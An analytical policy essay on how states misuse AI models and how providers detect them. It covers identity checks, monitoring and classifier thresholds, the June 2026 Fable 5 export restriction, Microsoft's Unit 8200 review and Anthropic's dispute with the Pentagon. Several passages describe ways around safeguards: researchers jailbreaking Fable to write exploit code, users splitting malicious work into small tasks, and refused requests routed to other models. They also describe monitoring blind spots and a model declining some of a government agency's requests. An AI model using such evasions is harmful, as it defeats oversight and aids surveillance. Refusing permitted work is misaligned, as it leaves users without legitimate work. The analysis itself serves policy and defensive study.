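Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos models. Vetting may explain the absence of Mythos, but not that of Fable, which is on general sale. Fable's safeguards may have deterred hackers, as Anthropic suggests, but safeguards against hacking would not stop someone from asking for a dossier on a Tibetan monk.

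Timing probably explains part of the pattern. The first Fable model, Fable 5, was released on 9 June. A government order took it offline three days later, and it returned on 1 July. Anthropic banned the accounts in its surveillance cases between January and July, so most of those users had little or no chance to try it.

They may not have needed it either, since a weaker model was enough to build Mali's surveillance platform. The statement is therefore poor evidence that restrictions keep states away from the strongest models. A count of suspected front companies that applied for access to Mythos and failed to get it would be better evidence.

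Access restrictions have apparently failed at least once. VKTR, a technology news site, carried a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous" AI within days of its launch. The report does not contradict Anthropic's statement, since a group can gain access without using it for an attack the company would count as misuse.

### The June 2026 restriction on Fable 5

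On 12 June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It put both under export controls, which limit the technology that foreigners may receive. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by LBC that this included its own foreign employees.

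Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. American hospitals and software firms therefore lost access too, although the rule concerned foreigners.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. Its tests included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so the ban could not keep that ability from China. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its tests covered only the weaknesses in Amazon's report, so they could not rule out a more dangerous way past the safeguards.

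Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to stop the technique. It said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Customers around the world regained access to Fable the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos to some of its foreign partners.

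Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, more information about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), which is a broader aim than fixing one flaw in a safeguard.

The episode shows that a government can quickly override a provider's decision and may have to explain little. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order. Ten days earlier, President Trump had created a voluntary process for testing advanced models, but the Commerce Department acted before that process could begin. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticises this unpredictability and calls on Congress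 to set testing standards and clear lines of responsibility. It also asks whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon influenced the order. The administration's allies denied that it did.

Acting quickly could be valuable if a model did give foreign spies a dangerous new ability. But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. A strict ban on foreigners would exclude a Ukrainian engineer defending a ministry and admit an American working secretly for a foreign service. It would not restrict US agencies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advises companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. If many companies adopt such controls, providers will hold far more identity data, and foreign customers will have to plan for losing access at short notice.

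### Can identity checks exclude a state?

A know-your-customer check mostly compares what customers say about themselves with official documents. States issue those documents, so a government can print a genuine passport in a false name. It can also register a company, hire staff and wait a year before applying for access. Intelligence services have long created cover identities and front companies. Even banks, which are legally required to identify their customers, still have trouble finding out who controls a shell company.

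A professional record is harder to fake than a passport, but a competent state hacking group may have members who can earn such a record. The state may not need to build a record at all if a real security firm will secretly work for it. The firm's documents would all be genuine, so the provider would have to discover that the firm had an undisclosed client.

Identity checks cannot reliably exclude a capable intelligence service, but they can make each account harder to obtain and replace. A service from an excluded country needs people or companies elsewhere to act for it, and any of them may make a mistake or talk to investigators. When a provider bans a front company that took a year to establish, the service loses more than it would if the account had required only an anonymous email address. The documents and payment records may also help investigators link accounts.

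The effect depends on how many accounts an operation needs. Large-scale distillation may require thousands, so the cost of each one matters. The operator who tried to recruit Uyghur informants in Syria could work alone and might have needed only one good cover.

Many state-linked users are less careful than a professional spy service. The user in the religious-affairs case, for example, disclosed working for the Chinese state. Universal identity checks might stop a provincial police desk or a student contractor, even if they failed against Russia's foreign intelligence service. But the less careful users worked with ordinary models, so to stop them a provider would have to check the identity of everyone, including people who only want help with a spreadsheet.

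## What can providers learn from monitoring use, and what do they miss?

Because identity checks cannot keep out every state-linked user, providers also monitor what customers do once they have access. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus that infects people. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but a military institute would do the work, so investigators looked further. Anthropic reports finding a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military ties, in countries where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network that relayed the requests, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days.

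### From a flagged request to a ban

Anthropic describes its work on misuse as six steps: detecting, investigating, attributing and disrupting misuse, strengthening safeguards, and sharing findings. Software does most of the detecting because no staff could read millions of conversations. Classifiers estimate how likely a request or reply is to break a rule. Anthropic trains some of its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules, such as rules that permit help with chemistry homework but not with making dangerous chemicals.

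If the estimate passes a set threshold, the provider can block the reply or take a milder step. When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards could pass risky questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a guide from the consultancy Forrester, cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in under 5 percent of sessions. A lower threshold would catch more misuse but also interrupt more people who ask harmless questions.

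A single request often reveals little, so providers also examine an account's history. Each task that GTG-1002 gave Claude looked legitimate on its own, and Anthropic detected the campaign only because it lasted so long. OpenAI (2025) also focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. One way to find such patterns is hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises individual conversations and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic used this method on agents that operate a computer to flag users who might be causing harm, and staff reviewed those users before taking any action.

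Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same operation. In the Chinese "public opinion" case, shared infrastructure led Anthropic to a second group of accounts, and the company has high confidence that the same actor was behind both. The link is weaker between two of the "stability maintenance" users, who connected through the same exit point of a commercial VPN, because unrelated customers can share an exit point.

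Human investigators make the final judgement about what an operation was for and who ran it. They compare what a user wrote with public sources, as they did with three Iranian propaganda institutions whose staff had hidden their location. The staff repeatedly named their employers and roles in conversation, and their documents carried official branding. Investigators also use AI to analyse data, and Anthropic's team relied heavily on Claude for this during the ten-day inquiry into GTG-1002.

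After a ban, the provider uses the operation's distinctive features to build new detections, because banned users often come back. Anthropic expects one propagandist in Bangladesh, who had used 29 accounts, to return, and has built detections around that person's habits. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

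### Tips and shared indicators

Some investigations begin with a tip from outside the company, as happened with the daily Russian radio material in the Central African Republic. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban, and this led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya that had no proven link to the government. Anthropic's own systems might have caught both operations later, but the tips suggest that a provider's monitoring can miss even frequent, repetitive misuse.

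Companies share indicators, including account names and characteristic ways of working, because each sees only part of an operation. A social media company can look for fake accounts that an AI company has identified, and another AI company can check whether the same people are using its models. SecurityBrief reports that Google disrupted several campaigns in 2026 by disabling accounts and other assets, and used what it had observed to improve its models' safety systems.

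Some indicators stay useful longer than others. An operator can replace a network address in minutes, but a habit such as using the same report template every day is harder to change. When companies share indicators, the recipient can easily check an address but may have to search the content of conversations to find a template. Sharing can also spread mistakes, since a person whom one company has wrongly identified may lose access to several services.

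Victims may benefit from a warning too. Anthropic notified organisations targeted by GTG-1002 where it thought this appropriate. In its accounts of the surveillance cases, it mentions sharing information with partners and authorities, but not warning the people under surveillance. A warning could be hard to deliver safely to someone in China whose messages the police may read.

### The model's own refusals

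A model can also refuse a request. Refusal comes mainly from the model's training and works separately from the provider's monitoring. It needs no stored data or prior suspicion of the user, but it depends on what the conversation reveals. Anthropic reported mixed results from refusals in its surveillance cases.

| User | What Claude refused | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Some of the same kind of work when it was divided into smaller tasks |
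| Two Iranian surveillance units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Many requests to build surveillance software |
| Police academy user in China | A weekly "stability maintenance" report, at first | Guidance that named ten citizens for "control" |
| Another user in the "stability maintenance" cases | No refusal reported | Work over many sessions, without any intervention |
| Operator recruiting Uyghur informants | Covert interrogation and large-scale creation of fake personas | Profiles, recruitment messages and translations |

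Claude was most likely to refuse when the harmful purpose of a request was obvious. It refused less reliably when the user asked for software or a small piece of a larger project. Refusals therefore work best against candid or careless users, though they still stopped some of the worst requests, as in the Central African Republic.

The figure of nine in ten comes from one user's requests, and Anthropic does not say how many there were. The figure is also weak evidence of how well refusals stop a whole operation, because a user can try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, a user would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in seven attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, but a persistent user still needs only one success. Monitoring can detect repeated refusals if the company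 keeps the data.

A refusal may also send the user elsewhere. In October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes online, though they attracted almost no attention. If the user had not come back, OpenAI would not have learned that its refusal had failed to stop the campaign.

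### Why most flags are wrong

State-run accounts are probably a tiny fraction of all accounts, which makes them hard to find even with an accurate detector. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider has 10,000,000 accounts and states run 100 of them. An automatic detector flags 90 percent of the state-run accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. The provider then checks each flagged account using separate evidence, such as its payment records and its links to other accounts. This check keeps 90 percent of the correct flags and 1 percent of the false ones.

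| Stage | State-run accounts | Other accounts | Share that are state-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the account check | 81 | About 100 | About 45% |

The detector wrongly flags only one ordinary account in a thousand, but there are so many ordinary accounts that more than 99 percent of its flags are wrong. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would close about 110 innocent accounts for each state-run one.

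The same calculation in odds shows how much each piece of evidence contributes. Before any evidence, the odds that a given account is state-run are about 1 to 100,000. The detector is 900 times as likely to flag a state-run account as an ordinary one (90 percent divided by 0.1 percent), so a flag raises the odds to about 0.9 to 100. The account check multiplies the odds by 90, which gives 81 to 100, or about 45 percent. If a tip from another company were ten times as likely to concern a state-run account as an ordinary one, it would raise the odds to 8.1 to 1, or 89 percent.

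This multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A second classifier that reads the same message would probably make many of the same mistakes. If it removed only half of the false flags, about 5,000 innocent accounts would still be flagged, and fewer than 2 percent of the flags would be right. An account's history and connections are more useful because they can contradict a misleading message. For example, Anthropic found that its classifier for nuclear weapons had flagged harmless discussions of current events. A further step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, then correctly identified them as harmless.

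The account check also makes human review more practical. If a reviewer needed half an hour per account, the detector's 10,090 flags would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. The 181 accounts left after the check would take about 90 hours. Reviewers could then spend much longer on each account, and they would need to, since more than half would still belong to innocent users. Providers can tolerate more errors when a mistake is only a nuisance, such as passing a biologist's question to a weaker model, than when it leads to a ban, which may leave an exiled journalist without a translator.

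The two stages together miss 19 of the 100 state-run accounts. A real provider would not know this number, because it cannot count accounts it has not found and rarely learns from another source how many state-run accounts there are. Providers do not publish the error rates of their systems for finding these accounts, so the real figures could be much better or worse.

Reviewers who find a link to a state also have to judge the work itself, because it may be ordinary. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Of nine accounts belonging to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing a drone swarm, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work.

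### When the provider keeps no data

To check an account, a provider needs a record of its activity, which many business customers do not want the provider to keep. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customers to let it store their conversations for 30 days, even those with an earlier agreement for zero data retention. According to Forrester's guide, Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log any staff access to it and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

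Businesses objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, and the company dropped it within months. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will store the data in cloud systems the customer controls. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes the company's claim that this gives customers "complete privacy" while preventing misuse. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention in the meantime.

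A bank that discovers misuse by an employee has good reason to hand over its records, but a front company for an intelligence service would want to withhold them. The system's value against disguised customers will therefore depend on what Anthropic's automatic checks can detect and report without the customer's cooperation. Anthropic has published little technical detail about this.

The virus case suggests that state-linked users benefit from zero retention. The platform used a zero-retention service that hid the content of its users' requests. After the bans, those users kept reaching Anthropic's models through partners with zero-retention arrangements. Classifiers can still block a request as it passes through such a service, but investigators cannot read earlier requests.

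Even retaining data for 30 days may be too short. An intelligence service can cultivate an informant or study a ministry for years, and investigators who become suspicious in the sixth month would find records of only the last 30 days. Longer retention would help them, but it would also expose more of every other customer's data to theft or legal demands.

### Deployments and users that the provider cannot see

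Many customers use a model through another company's cloud, so the model's maker may see less than it would on its own service. AWS's *Data retention*, a guide to Amazon's cloud platform, describes a mode in which Amazon neither stores requests and replies nor shares them with the model's maker. AWS requires customers to allow this sharing before they can use certain models, and gives the example of Fable 5, whose retention rule Anthropic has since relaxed. Anthropic says its policies for its strongest models apply wherever customers use them, including on other companies' clouds, but they are harder to enforce where Anthropic receives no data.

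Stolen credentials create a different problem, because the provider sees the activity but attributes it to the customer. A French-speaking activist hacked political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. Google described an intruder who broke into an organisation's cloud account and switched on AI services there. Neither attacker is known to have worked for a state, but a state could do the same. The provider might then ban the victim, and the account's long history of legitimate use would make the misuse harder to notice.

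Providers also cannot see work that users move to a competitor's model. The platform in the virus case sent another company's model the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could see the code that routed these requests, since Claude had written much of it, but not the other model's answers.

### Work that looks ordinary

Even with complete records, a provider may not recognise misuse. Much of the work on Mali's interception platform was the kind of software engineering that telephone companies also need. The Iranian units asked for a web interface and fixes to a case-management system that could have belonged to a hospital or a court. A user at a design bureau in Moscow wanted price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, probably for goods that Russia's government and defence industry would use. Anthropic says such procurement is particularly hard to detect because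 each request seems mundane.

A stricter classifier would not solve this problem, because it would also block telecom engineers and purchasing managers. After reviewing its biology cases, Anthropic concluded that a classifier could not reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical fields where the same work can help or harm. It now argues that companies should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. Vetting is less practical for everyday work.

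An AI company can see an influence operation while people are still planning it, before a social media company has any posts to examine. But it may misjudge the operation's size if the model did only part of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation that had set up a false research centre in Latin America (OpenAI, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. A classifier for AI-written propaganda would have missed much of this material.

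### Is monitoring a form of surveillance?

A company that reads its customers' requests to find government surveillance is also conducting surveillance. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and businesses give agents access to confidential files. The company's methods resemble those of the security desks that Anthropic banned, which used software to read large amounts of text and pick out people for closer attention. Anthropic expects AI companies to gain knowledge of threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". It presents this as a benefit to the public, but such extensive knowledge also gives the companies power.

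Anthropic's investigation of distillation shows that monitoring can reach beyond a provider's own customers. It found that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. From these requests, Anthropic learned that a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military was analysing footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and that engineers were building a police system to compare people's movements with their records. These were valuable discoveries about state surveillance, but the users had never agreed to deal with Anthropic. A third Chinese company, Xiaomi, sent Claude stored conversations containing the names, contact details and other sensitive data of hundreds of people, most of whom had presumably done nothing to warrant investigation.

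Governments can seek the same data. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, which made the records of users who had no part in the lawsuit available for use in it. Anthropic promised the US government more information about misuse when it negotiated the return of Fable 5. Monitoring may protect a dissident if the provider detects the police unit watching them, but it may also put them at risk if the provider keeps records of their own conversations that a government can demand.

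Providers reply that staff don't have to read everything, because software can examine the traffic and pass only suspicious cases to a person. Providers can also log each time an employee opens a conversation. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Strengthens AI Safeguards for Claude* says the company also studies traffic with privacy-preserving tools. The best known of these, Clio, groups similar conversations, removes private details from the summaries and leaves out groups that are too small. This works well for learning how millions of people use a model, but less well for finding a single police desk, because the rules that protect unusual users' privacy also hide unusual operations. To act against a particular account, investigators eventually have to identify it.

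A company can also investigate without reading content, as Microsoft did when it examined its own business records on an Israeli military customer. Payment details, network addresses and the volume of requests can show that accounts are connected or that someone is using them from an excluded country. But a company cannot tell from these records whether a user is compiling a dossier on a monk or is a student writing an essay about one. The records can also be sensitive, since a list of who connected, when and from where may be enough to locate an exile.

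These methods reduce how much employees see, but they do not settle who supervises the company. It still writes the rules, sets the thresholds and decides what to tell governments. Its power is narrower than a state's, because it can close an account but cannot arrest anyone, and a dissatisfied customer can usually switch to another provider. The difference shrinks when the company passes a customer's name to the police. Outside auditors could check how often the company flags innocent people and how often staff read their conversations, and an effective appeals process would give wrongly banned users a chance to explain.

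## What happens when a government is the provider's own customer?

Even when a government buys AI services openly, the provider may know little about how it uses them. Defence and intelligence agencies often run models on systems the provider cannot inspect. They can also put pressure on a company in ways an anonymous account holder cannot. Microsoft had a dispute over a declared government customer in Israel in 2025, and Anthropic had one in the United States a few months later.

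### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Israel's Ministry of Defense buys software, cloud storage and AI services from Microsoft on ordinary commercial terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. After employees and members of the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, the company reviewed the relationship with help from an outside firm, interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents. Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

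On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's main eavesdropping service, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit reportedly collected calls from the general population, not only from suspects. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling and a technical consultancy.

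Microsoft promises customers that it will not read their content, so the investigators examined the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, rather than the recordings. The records supported parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. It did not name the unit, and it kept its other contracts with Israel, including work on cybersecurity.

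The newspaper's sources knew what the stored files were, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that those sources had information the company could not get. Microsoft's first review had cleared the ministry only months earlier. A provider that respects its customers' privacy may therefore learn of a government's misuse only when somebody leaks it.

An Israeli official said the army had lost no operational capability. The official had a reason to play down the damage, but the claim is plausible. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and Microsoft did not act until seven weeks after the article. Microsoft risked fairly little by cutting off the unit, since Israel is a minor part of its market and is not its home regulator.

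### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the second dispute. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers.

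Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, so the Pentagon could use Claude for some of the kinds of work that got Russian and Chinese users banned. It still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. These limits caused no trouble at first. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

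That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written to address some kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. US agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, for example, and an agent could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

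A dispute over one military operation made the negotiations harder. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identified it as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Michael also said Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit, which would be hard in the middle of a battle.

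On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if the company refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred any company that did business with the military from dealing commercially with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. A day later Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

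### Two rulings under two statutes

Hegseth applied the label under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a provision on military procurement that dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
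| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a system | The same kinds of sabotage, but also to "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
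| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Both rulings can stand because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under the 2018 law, so Judge Lin could not review one. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. In the majority's view, a company that openly insists on its contract terms is a person who can deny the government the use of a product, even if it is not an adversary.

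The 2018 law bars Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain as a contractor or subcontractor. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order against contractors. Civilian agencies can therefore still buy Claude, and defence contractors can use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, because they concern the same events. Lin relied on Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had also not mentioned a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. The appeals court drew the opposite conclusion from the timing. In the passages quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing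 to Agree* (2026), the majority notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept expanding its business with the company until Anthropic refused the clause. Because Amodei refused in a public statement, the timing alone cannot show whether the government was reacting to the refusal or to the publicity.

The judges also differed on how much control a provider keeps. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model once in use, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new model first. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) focuses on the period before deployment, when Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. These had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and the Pentagon would have to accept new versions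 eventually because it could not use models that "remain trapped in amber". In one known, less dramatic case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model in 2025. The model declined some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the other case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than similar models. Concern about unpredictability alone therefore does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

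Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals court's ruling. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view, Congress did not mean to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The majority replied that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

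CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its argument is still persuasive, because almost any software licence lets a supplier deny some use of its product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's record pointed to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive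 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that none had raised such concerns, and that none would ever hold a veto. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The terms OpenAI has published allow the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", but they also contain limits:

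- The Pentagon may not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it has bought. OpenAI added this wording a few days later, after criticism.
- The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.
- The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, need a further agreement before they can use the service.

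The limit on weapons depends on the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon could loosen it without OpenAI's consent. The limit on surveillance is firmer, but what counts as intentional is open to dispute. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal message, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal.

OpenAI may be better able to enforce its terms than Anthropic, whose wording was stricter. OpenAI said it would run the models in its own cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the system could not block anything.

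Other companies seem to have accepted weaker protections. Press reports in February said xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly states that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful decisions, which would make these restrictions closer to advice than to limits. The companies have not published their full contracts, so outsiders have to judge the terms from excerpts and leaks.

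### What a provider can do

A contract term is the easiest limit to write, but a provider can respond to a breach only if it knows about it. Terms still have some effect inside a government because an official who wants to stay within the rules can cite them, and a whistleblower can point to a clear breach. Precise wording helps. For example, "mass surveillance" could mean collecting everyone's data or searching data the government already holds, and officials are likely to choose the narrower reading.

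A refusal trained into the model works even where the provider cannot see the customer's requests. But the customer can find the refusal in testing, then ask for a version without it or choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a legal risk, because the majority treated such restrictions as evidence that Anthropic could deny the Pentagon the use of a product.

A right to audit would let the provider, or someone it trusts, check how the customer uses the service. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic had a working audit right in its dispute. Microsoft had to infer its customer's conduct from Microsoft's own business records, and Anthropic could not directly observe how the Pentagon used its service. Intelligence agencies have good reason to keep outsiders away from their logs, which could reveal whom they are watching. A contract could instead require inspectors with security clearances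 to examine the logs and tell the provider only whether the agency had kept to the terms. The provider would then depend on the inspectors' independence.

A provider can also withdraw its service. Microsoft could do so quickly because the storage was on its own computers. Anthropic could not have switched off a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, but it could have refused to supply the next one. Sudden withdrawal may endanger people who had no part in the misuse, such as soldiers who rely on a translation tool. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have avoided this danger.

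### What a government can do in return

A government's mildest response is to buy from someone else. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to do this. The supply-chain label goes further because it also applies to contractors who use the product in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic feared that the measures together would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total revenue in 2026 by several billion dollars.

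Hegseth's order that military contractors must stop all business with Anthropic had no basis in law, as the government later conceded, but it still hurt the company. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, a month after Hegseth's announcement. A smaller company might not have been able to afford the lawsuit or stay in business that long.

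A government can also try to force a company to cooperate. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. No court has decided whether the law could force an AI company to supply a model without its usual restrictions, or to train a new one. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the law. President Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the six months agencies were to spend phasing out its products.

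A 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple offers a partial precedent. The FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way in, so no higher court ruled on whether the government can make a company weaken its product. The digital-rights group EFF argues in its *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. If courts agreed, the US government would find it much harder to compel such changes.

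Other governments have broader powers. British law lets ministers secretly order technology companies to remain able to hand over data. After reportedly receiving such an order in 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese provider could not expect an independent court to hear a challenge, and without courts willing to protect it, a provider cannot act as a check on its own government.

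The US government also treated Anthropic inconsistently. In April, while the label was in force, news reports said that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun using the company's Mythos model. Lin took this kind of cooperation as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Such cooperation also shows that a provider with a scarce product has some bargaining power, even against its own government.

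### Who should decide?

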